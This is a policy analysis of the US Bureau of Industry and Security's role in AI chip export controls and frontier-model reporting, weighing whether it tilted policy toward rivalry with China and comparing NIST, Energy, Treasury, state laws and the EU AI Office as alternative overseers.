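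Presidents should decide what the country gives up in a negotiation, because that is a policy choice. Whether a particular company is diverting chips is mostly a question of evidence. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was a policy choice, announced publicly with known terms and an end date. The pause in Entity List additions mixed policy with evidence. For 13 months, companies stayed off the list whatever officials knew about them, and no agency published a decision to stop adding them. Responsibility was even less clear in the Megaspeed case, where people inside the government disagreed about who was holding it up.

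Commerce's main power in these episodes was to delay. It could not keep the Affiliates Rule in force once the White House wanted a deal, and it issued a remote access rule that others had written. But while it held back, four other agencies could not get a company listed for months, even though three of them could have formed a majority on the committee. A department with that power can hold up a decision without winning the argument, until the other side makes further delay harder, as Bessent did by going on television.

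Congress could reduce this power without moving the bureau. It could require the End-User Review Committee to vote within a set time when two departments ask for a listing, and require BIS to publish the result unless the president objects in writing. The president would still have the final say, but would have to exercise it openly. Because removing a company takes a unanimous vote, exporters might fear hasty listings, so Congress would also need to speed up appeals for companies listed by mistake.

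The rule would also help in judging the past year. Outsiders can't currently tell whether State and Defense ever put Megaspeed to a vote or accepted the delay until it became embarrassing. Lutnick will presumably face that question in his sworn Senate interview.

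## Did the choice of agency tilt AI policy toward rivalry?

Critics of the AI race can argue that US policy came to treat AI computing power more as a matter of competition with China than as a safety problem the two countries share, because compute governance sat in an agency whose law and habits concern adversaries. BIS often issues what the White House or the Treasury has already decided, so it is unlikely to have set national strategy itself. But the people who carry out a policy also shape it through the questions they ask and the rules they know how to write.

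The complaint has three versions. BIS may have caused the tilt, in which case another agency would have produced a policy more concerned with safety. It may have preserved a tilt that presidents and Congress chose, because permanent rules and staff kept the policy going after the officials who made it left. Or it may only have reflected their choice, in which case any other agency would have done much the same. Moving the safety work to another agency would help a great deal if BIS caused the tilt, but hardly at all if BIS only reflected it.

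Only some of the work could have gone to another agency. ECRA puts export licensing in the Commerce Department, so the October 2022 chip rules could hardly have come from anywhere else. But in 2023 President Biden could choose which agency would collect safety reports from American AI developers, and he chose Commerce. The claim that BIS caused the tilt toward rivalry therefore depends mostly on what happened to those reports.

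### Why the government wanted a lead

BIS justified the 2022 chip rules almost entirely by what China might do with the chips. In the rule, BIS cited China's military modernization, including weapons of mass destruction, and its human rights abuses. In its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS added that China used such chips to make faster military decisions and improve its autonomous military systems. Alan Estevez, then head of the bureau, said his "north star" was to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services. Another official, Thea Rozman Kendler, pointed out that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was using its computing power to watch its citizens.

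The press release does not mention AI accidents, systems that escape human control, or any other danger both countries face. Few people would expect an export rule to deal with accidents, so the omission proves little by itself, but it does show that the policy began with a concern about a rival government.

The White House had the same concern. Three weeks before the rules came out, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan gave a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on technology competition. He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" in key technologies, staying only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He also said sanctions had forced the Russians to put dishwasher chips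 in military equipment, and concluded that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as prevent harm.

The dates do not prove that BIS got the idea from Sullivan, because the bureau sent its letters to Nvidia and AMD in late August, before he spoke, and Estevez had announced a review of export policy toward China in July. The change that Sullivan described is better evidence. BIS already had its ECRA powers and its focus on adversaries when the government was content with a lead of a couple of generations, so the agency's character did not require the largest possible lead, and something else must have changed.

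Sullivan later told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that he had felt responsible for playing a central role in designing and carrying out China strategy. His account fits what is known about the chip rules, since his staff supplied much of the thinking behind them, though former officials can exaggerate their importance.

### The phrase "AI arms race"

The title of Kessler's budget testimony is weak evidence that BIS itself sees AI as an arms race. His written statement of July 2026 is called "FY27 BIS Budget: the AI Arms Race and the ICTS Office", but he does not mention AI anywhere below the title. He discusses penalties, tariffs, diverted servers and foreign software in cars.

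The phrase "AI arms race" probably came from Congress. A week before Kessler's 2025 budget hearing, a House subcommittee announced the hearing's subject as "Export Controls and the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget*, 2025). In his opening statement, the subcommittee's chairman, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, called the bureau's mission critical to winning that race against the Chinese Communist Party (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement*, 2025). In January 2026 the full committee used the phrase for a hearing on competition with China that did not concern the BIS budget. A witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, testified there (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese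 Communist Party*, 2026).

Still, BIS had a reason to go along with the committee's language. In 2025 Kessler told the subcommittee that a bigger budget was a matter of national security in the global AI race, according to Axios. An official who needs money from lawmakers worried about China will naturally describe his work as part of that contest. If they fund it on those terms, the agency grows in that direction. The 2027 request would add hundreds of enforcement posts and none for evaluating AI models. That request is some of the better evidence that BIS helps preserve the tilt toward rivalry, since a larger enforcement branch would remain under a new president.

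The talk of a race spread well beyond export controls. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have "almost entirely" constructed and promoted the story that China is racing to superintelligence. The paper adds that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. If that is right, BIS was one of many organizations that took up the story rather than an important source of it.

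### A safety task in defense language

BIS presented its safety work as defense work. When it proposed quarterly reports from AI developers in September 2024, it said in a press release that they would help Commerce assess "defense-relevant capabilities". Estevez compared them to the surveys of military suppliers that BIS had long carried out. BIS also said the information would help make AI systems safe and reliable, and gave "furthering America's technological leadership" as one reason this mattered.

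The language is weak evidence that the agency changed the policy, because the Defense Production Act would have required any other agency to use it. The questions came from Biden's order, which covered models that might evade human control as well as models that might help an enemy. BIS kept the subjects that the order required. It also wanted to limit misuse by "non-state actors", a danger that would exist even if China had no AI industry.

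The strongest evidence that BIS shaped the policy is that Biden's order and the diffusion rule used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations for different purposes. The order required developers who exceeded it to tell the government what their models could do. Under the rule, whether a developer needed a license depended on who would hold the weights. A developer could have needed a license to send the weights of a harmless closed model above the threshold to Argentina, but not to train a dangerous one in Texas and sell access to it there.

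BIS can refuse to let an item go to a person or place, so whatever its officials believe, they have to turn any safety concern that reaches the licensing system into a question about destinations and owners. The diffusion rule had aims beyond rivalry, such as preventing the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, but BIS could pursue them only by deciding which countries and companies to trust.

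However, the White House wanted both schemes, and Sullivan presented the diffusion rule as a way to keep frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries. BIS's influence on the form of the policy is therefore clearer than its influence on the purpose.

### What survived January 2025

President Trump revoked the order behind the safety reports on his first day back in office but kept the chip controls on China. Their legal status helps explain the difference. The chip rules were binding regulations that would stay in force until someone changed them, while the quarterly reporting requirement was still only a proposal. The outcome is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that BIS preserved the part of its work that suited an export-control agency.

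That explanation fails for the diffusion rule, which was also a binding BIS regulation. Trump's officials disliked it and stopped enforcing it within four months. The law didn't prevent them from surveying AI developers again, but they chose not to. They did want the controls aimed at China. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of open-weight models, notes that the government's July 2025 plan for AI called for stronger enforcement of controls on computing power.

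The law BIS operates under made the China controls easier to keep, but the president's wishes decided what survived, as one would expect if the agency mostly reflects the government of the day. BIS might have preserved more of its safety work if it had built an office of model evaluators with a budget and supporters in Congress. It had not done so by January 2025, and officials in any agency would have struggled to save a program that was only a year old.

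### Selling chips to a rival

The chip sales of 2025 and 2026 are evidence against a steady tilt toward rivalry. Rendall and colleagues cite the H200 decision as a sign that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. David Feith, a former White House official who wants stricter controls, told the Senate in June 2026 that policy on advanced chips had become less clear (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026). The administration also suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a deal over rare earths.

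The H200 policy comes close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. China may buy a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best while American companies use the newer one. Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that the United States could allow sales of the current generation, Blackwell, in two or three years, once it was no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an aggregator's summary of press reports. BIS wrote the rule for this reversal, as it had written the rules for Sullivan's policy.

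These decisions weaken the idea that BIS locked the country into denying China chips, but they do much less to show that policy moved toward shared safety. White House officials defended the H200 sales as a way to hold back Huawei, which is a competitive argument. The license conditions covered American supply, quantities and military users, but did not require Chinese buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities. A control that the president exchanges for minerals serves trade diplomacy but does not make AI systems safer.

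### Talks in Geneva, Washington and Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, seven months after BIS tightened the chip rules. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, not BIS, led the American delegation, which included Commerce officials (Watson 2024, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*). Chhabra had worked on technology policy at the White House while the 2022 chip rules were being written. The White House staff evidently saw no contradiction in restricting China's access to chips and discussing AI risk with Beijing.

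The US and China both brought their rivalry into a meeting about AI risk. The Americans spoke about keeping AI safe, secure and trustworthy, and raised concerns about its misuse, including by China, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. The Chinese side protested against American "restrictions and pressure" in AI.

The 2026 talks went further but became more closely tied to trade. In September the two governments discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). A few days later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the administration's preferred term for AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S.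 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to warn each other directly about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Critics say American policy neglects this shared safety problem. Less than a week after Bessent's remarks, BIS released the remote access rule, which his department had helped draft. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On November 20 Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions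 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The sequence is good evidence that new chip controls need not end safety talks, but weaker evidence of cooperation on safety itself. The two governments have promised to exchange information and stated a principle about military decisions, neither of which commits an AI developer to anything. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

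### How China describes the controls

Chinese officials say they want to cooperate on AI safety but that the chip controls get in the way. In its account of the Geneva talks, the Chinese government said it was ready to work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework for AI, with the United Nations as the main channel, and objected to American "restrictions and repression". A commentary by RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, took the complaint seriously and argued that neither side could fully separate AI talks from the wider relationship between the two countries.

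Beijing responded similarly in November 2026. Its foreign and commerce ministries opposed the remote access rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But at the summit that week, Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks so that the technology would always remain under human control. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, described the rule as a new source of friction that the two sides had to manage and said the United States should take concrete steps to deal with it (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). He did not suggest that China should stop talking about AI until Washington withdrew the rule.

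China wants the controls lifted, so its officials have a reason to overstate how much the controls harm cooperation. Their behavior is better evidence than their statements, and they have kept coming to meetings. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised greater cooperation on AI while still threatening to retaliate over chips. The talks might have achieved more without the controls, though, particularly if Chinese officials suspect that American questions about their models are meant to find out what to restrict next.

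American and Chinese researchers have kept working together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) found that they collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do, including on AI safety. China overtook Britain as the most frequent partner of American researchers in 2017 and stayed ahead after the chip rules. According to the paper, the controls have affected cooperation on AI, although most American safety research has no foreign co-author. Published safety research generally needs no export license, which may be one reason this work continued.

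China is also building its own institutions. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, countries at a July 2026 conference agreed to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Beijing might have pursued this anyway to gain influence over AI rules, so it would be a mistake to blame the chip controls alone for a division into separate camps.

### Did the controls slow China or spur it on?

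Export controls can slow Chinese laboratories by leaving them with fewer good chips. They can also make Chinese leaders and companies try harder, which would intensify the race even if it did not speed up their progress.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and that laboratories adapted by using permitted chips and models that needed less computing power. Its main example is DeepSeek, which used Nvidia's H800. A January 2025 Brookings article went further, arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of racing without safeguards, cites that article and a CSIS warning that Chinese firms were designing American parts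 out of their products.

DeepSeek is a poor test of the Brookings argument because the H800 was an H100 with slower links. DeepSeek's success with those chips shows how little the 2022 limits took away, and is weak evidence of how Chinese engineers perform under tight controls. Efficiency also does not replace computing power, since a laboratory that learns to train a model with half the chips could train a better one with all of them. For the argument to hold, the controls would have to lead engineers to methods they would never have looked for with plentiful chips, and those methods would have to help China more than the missing chips hurt it. DeepSeek also published much of its work, so American companies could use it.

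*Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from releasing one it has already trained. The controls offer little protection against the misuse of models that are already public, which is a large part of the safety problem.

It is harder to know whether the controls made Beijing more determined to reach the most powerful AI first. After four years of chip controls, Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they worry that it may feel compelled to join a race if Americans keep insisting one is under way. The controls probably strengthened China's effort to make its own chips, though Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance before 2022. There is better evidence that the controls slowed China somewhat than that they set off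 a race.

### What a lead is good for

Some people who worry about AI safety support the controls. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that "a healthy lead" would let the United States spend extra time on safety at the critical moment and negotiate an international safety regime from a position ahead of its rivals. On this view, rivalry and safety need not conflict, and an agency that keeps China behind also helps safety.

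*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that keeping the export controls lets the countries that dominate the chip supply chain use that position later for other goals. For example, they could agree to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections of their data centers, much as governments make nuclear trade conditional on safeguards. BIS would be a natural agency to issue the licenses. But if the United States sells the chips first, it will have less to offer in return for inspections.

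Sullivan gives a more political defense. He told The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, that the Biden administration's approach had been to "compete like hell" while managing the competition so it did not become conflict. He thought this could work even with very powerful AI. The Geneva talks, held while the controls were in force, are consistent with his account.

Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner did not explain how the plan would work. China might attack before it fell hopelessly behind, or might refuse the safety regime that Washington wanted. They also doubt that the American government would treat safety as an important goal. Fear of losing can make officials careless, and Rendall and colleagues quote three other writers, who warn that governments in a race might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse.

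A lead over China is also hard to use for safety in practice, because American companies compete with each other. Suppose the best American laboratory is 12 months ahead of the best Chinese one and two months ahead of its nearest American competitor. If it stops for six months to study a dangerous model and the others keep going, the United States is still ten months ahead of China, but the laboratory is four months behind its American competitor. Its managers would be reluctant to stop even though the country would keep most of its lead. The government would have to make both American companies stop, or persuade them to agree. BIS can create a lead over China through export controls, but ECRA gives it no power to make companies in Texas or California use that lead for safety.

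President Trump's statements suggest that he does not want to use the American lead for safety. In September 2026 he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, praised the remote access rule because it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race", and did not mention using the lead for safety. Aschenbrenner's argument could still be right under a different government. So far, the lead has been used as an argument against new rules at least as often as a reason to think the US has room for them.

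### Comparisons that could settle the cause

The change of president in January 2025 is the closest thing to an experiment. The safety work stopped within days, though the agency and its statute stayed the same. This is strong evidence that BIS did not cause the tilt by itself, because it had been doing safety work under a president who wanted it. The change does not show what would have happened if another agency had held the reports.

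The AI Safety Institute at NIST is a useful comparison because NIST belongs to the same department as BIS and served the same two presidents, but has no export-control mandate. If the institute also shifted its focus to China after January 2025, the president's priorities would explain the change better than the character of BIS. If it kept asking American developers about dangerous models while BIS stopped, the choice of agency would look much more important. Comparisons with other governments would be less useful, since an agency in a country without leading AI companies or control of the chip supply has fewer chances to use computing power against rivals.

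Records from 2023 could show whether the White House considered another agency for the reports, and whether BIS changed the order's questions. If BIS officials dropped questions about loss of control and added questions about Chinese theft, they helped to create the tilt, but if they passed on the order's questions unchanged, they were carrying out someone else's policy. It would also help to know whether they sent any alarming test results to people who could assess them or treated them mainly as a reason to protect the model from China.

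The companies' answers are secret, but Congress could ask BIS for the blank questionnaire and compare it line by line with Biden's order.

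## Other possible homes

The Institute for Law & AI divides compute governance into three jobs: tracking and licensing the hardware for frontier models, doing the same for their training, and licensing their spread. BIS has the strongest claim to overseeing hardware when chips are exported, so alternatives to BIS matter most for overseeing training.

### The testing center at NIST

The nearest alternative is the AI Safety Institute at NIST, which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. Commerce set it up after Biden's 2023 executive order. In October 2024 a national security memorandum made it the center of the government's testing of advanced models. By then, according to the Commerce Department, it had finished testing one new model before release. Its staff study what models can do, and BIS lacks that expertise.

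One example of this work is DualChem, a test the center developed with the company Scale AI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they had recognized that a question might be dangerous, which the government could not have learned from records of chip sales.

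But NIST cannot compel anyone to cooperate. It can test a public model without permission, but it needs the developer's agreement to test a model before release, when testing is more useful for preventing harm.

The center is also very small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press story that La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. At the $308,000 that BIS has budgeted for each new engineer, the center's whole budget would pay for about 32 people. In April 2026 the center's new director left within days. His successor resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. The center also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August Congress began asking why.

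The history of NIST's AI Safety Institute helps show whether BIS tilted AI policy toward rivalry with China. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to evaluate foreign AI systems as well as American ones. That September it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models. NIST has no export mandate, so this suggests that the president's priorities mattered more than the choice of agency. But the center kept working with American developers after BIS had stopped asking them about their models, so the agency probably made some difference too.

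In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think the connection could bring the center more money and attention. Either way, moving the reports from BIS to NIST would not free them from political control, and both agencies answer to Lutnick.

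The two agencies could share the work, with BIS using the Defense Production Act to demand test results and NIST judging the quality of the tests. Biden's order roughly followed this plan. The plan needs no new statute as long as Congress keeps the act in force, but it does need more testers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

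### The Energy Department

The Energy Department's national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers, so the department's staff have experience buying and operating large clusters of AI chips. They also have security clearances and knowledge of nuclear weapons. If a model gives instructions for part of a nuclear bomb, someone has to judge whether they would work, and few people at BIS or NIST could. The department already reviews export license applications.

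Its legal powers over AI are narrow. The Atomic Energy Act forbids disclosing "Restricted Data", meaning secret information about nuclear weapons. The Institute for Law & AI lists the act as a possible basis for licensing the training and release of models, but considers this somewhat unlikely without new legislation. The act would be an odd basis for regulating a model whose main danger was cyberattacks.

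Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed filling that gap in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing program at the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could not deploy such a model without taking part and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The department would have both the power to demand a model and scientists who could examine it, a combination BIS never had.

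The Department of Energy also promotes AI, though, and its laboratories work with the companies it would have to judge. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate commission. The same objection applies to Commerce, which encourages companies to sell American chips abroad while BIS decides which sales to stop.

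### The Treasury

Scott Bessent's dispute with Lutnick made the Treasury look like a stricter home for chip controls. Its sanctions office can freeze a foreign company's American assets and cut it off from dollar payments, a much heavier penalty than losing access to American chips. The Treasury also receives banks' reports of suspicious payments, which would help investigators trace the money behind smuggled servers.

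The Treasury also uses computing thresholds. Since January 2025, its rules have barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Investors must notify the Treasury about some deals involving models above 10²³. A financial regulator can evidently write such a rule, although it relies on investors to determine how much computing a Chinese company used.

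The Treasury's sanctions rest mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which was also the basis for Biden's cloud proposal. That law does not cover an American company training a model on its own chips in the United States. The Treasury also has few people who could evaluate a chip design.

Moving chip controls to the Treasury would appeal most to critics who think Commerce is too close to Nvidia. It would do little for critics of the AI race, because sanctions officials are at least as focused on foreign adversaries as BIS is. The Treasury might not stay strict either. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and described the H20 restrictions as a bargaining chip.

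### A new licensing agency

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke the licenses. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed an independent licensing body that September. In April 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three colleagues considered several homes for AI oversight, including Commerce, Energy and a new agency. That December, they and a fifth senator introduced a bill that would have put a new AI review office in Commerce.

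The Institute for Law & AI argues that presidents generally should not create a comprehensive licensing program for a transformative technology without Congress, which is the best legal argument for a new agency. Congress could direct that agency to address dangerous models wherever their developers are, and authorize it to inspect laboratories in the United States.

But the new agency would start with no staff, records or enforcement practice. BIS would still hold the chip data, so the two would need a legal way to share it. The agency would also have to compete for the few available model testers with CAISI and with AI companies, which pay far more. Its relationship with industry would not necessarily be healthier than BIS's, since it would focus almost entirely on a handful of developers. Large companies may welcome licenses that smaller rivals cannot easily get.

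| Possible home | Chip expertise | Power to compel | Data | Staff | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Strong | Export licenses; surveys under the Defense Production Act | Chip exports and foundry reports | Many investigators, no model testers | Deny technology to adversaries and support trade |
| CAISSI at NIST | Limited | None | Tests of public models and voluntary access | Model testers on a $10 million budget | Measure AI systems |
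| Energy | Strong, as an operator | Nuclear secrets; more under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Its own clusters and classified tests | Many cleared scientists | Nuclear weapons, energy and science |
| Treasury | Weak | Sanctions and limits on investment | Bank reports and notices from investors | Sanctions and finance specialists | Foreign threats and finance |
| New agency | To be hired | Whatever Congress grants | None at first | None at first | Whatever Congress sets |

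The case for moving chip export controls out of BIS is weak, because any other agency would need years to learn what BIS already knows. The Department of Energy or a new agency could oversee domestic training better than BIS, but only after Congress acts. Until then, BIS and CAISI together are probably the best choice, mainly because Commerce can already demand the information.

### Reporting to the states

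State legislatures acted after Trump revoked Biden's order. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. It counts the computing used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, which settles a question BIS had left open.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects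 employees who report serious dangers, which partly addresses the criticism that BIS would have heard only from the companies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it uses the same computing threshold and the same revenue test for large developers. These developers have only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

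Illinois went further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). California then passed legislation in 2026 to validate AI auditors. Validation matters because an audit is worth little if a company can hire the auditor that is easiest to satisfy.

These laws show that an agency can collect frontier-AI reports without export expertise. They also leave gaps that BIS would have covered. Neither California nor New York requires the owners of large computing clusters to report them, so a state official who doubts a company's figure for a training run has no independent record of the company's chips. State officials also generally lack access to classified information about weapons or foreign spying. The laws face a political threat as well, because in December 2025 Trump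 ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Union has given the job to a regulator with no power over exports. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

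The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these developers. They must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order it off the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well the office uses them.

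The EU AI Act applies its compute threshold more flexibly than BIS's 2024 proposal did. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous even though it exceeds the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with less compute because of its abilities or number of users. This makes it less of a problem if the threshold becomes outdated, but it requires officials who can judge models.

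The EU's AI Office has authority over American companies because they sell in Europe. It does not assess whether a model might help China, since national governments handle export licenses in the EU. It is therefore the clearest counterexample to the idea that a government must put computing thresholds in an export-control agency. But the EU began by passing a statute, whereas Biden had to use existing powers. The AI Office also has no equivalent of BIS's foundry reports, so it relies heavily on developers' estimates of their own computing.

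### The federal arrangements of autumn 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, gives BIS no role. According to Crowell & Moring, the one-page document commits the companies to internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or choose a single testing method.

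Reports under the accord go to the company's own board, and a company that broke its promise in 2026 would face no penalty under the accord. In 2024, by contrast, anyone who willfully refused to give BIS red-team results risked a fine or prison. The Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

Trump's voluntary program for testing models before release is harder to judge. The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but it did not publish the text, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The Congressional Research Service did not list BIS among the bodies with roles in the June order behind the program.

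On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Bessent and Vice President JD Vance are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). None of the publicly named officials is from Commerce.

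The Force might still create work for BIS. It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* summarizes press accounts of its charter. They say the Force may consider a law requiring AI laboratories to report security breaches and bypasses of a model's safety limits to the government, and that it will work with the Pentagon, the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, and the Federal Trade Commission. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* says the Force will also review how the government now learns of such incidents and recommend improvements under existing powers. The survey power that BIS used in 2024 is one of the few existing powers that could compel developers to answer.

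According to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew whether the role would include safety standards or reviews of advanced models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and a Pentagon official treats model safety as a national security matter suited to secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Critics of BIS make a similar complaint about export officials, so leaving BIS out of the new arrangements has not removed the problem.
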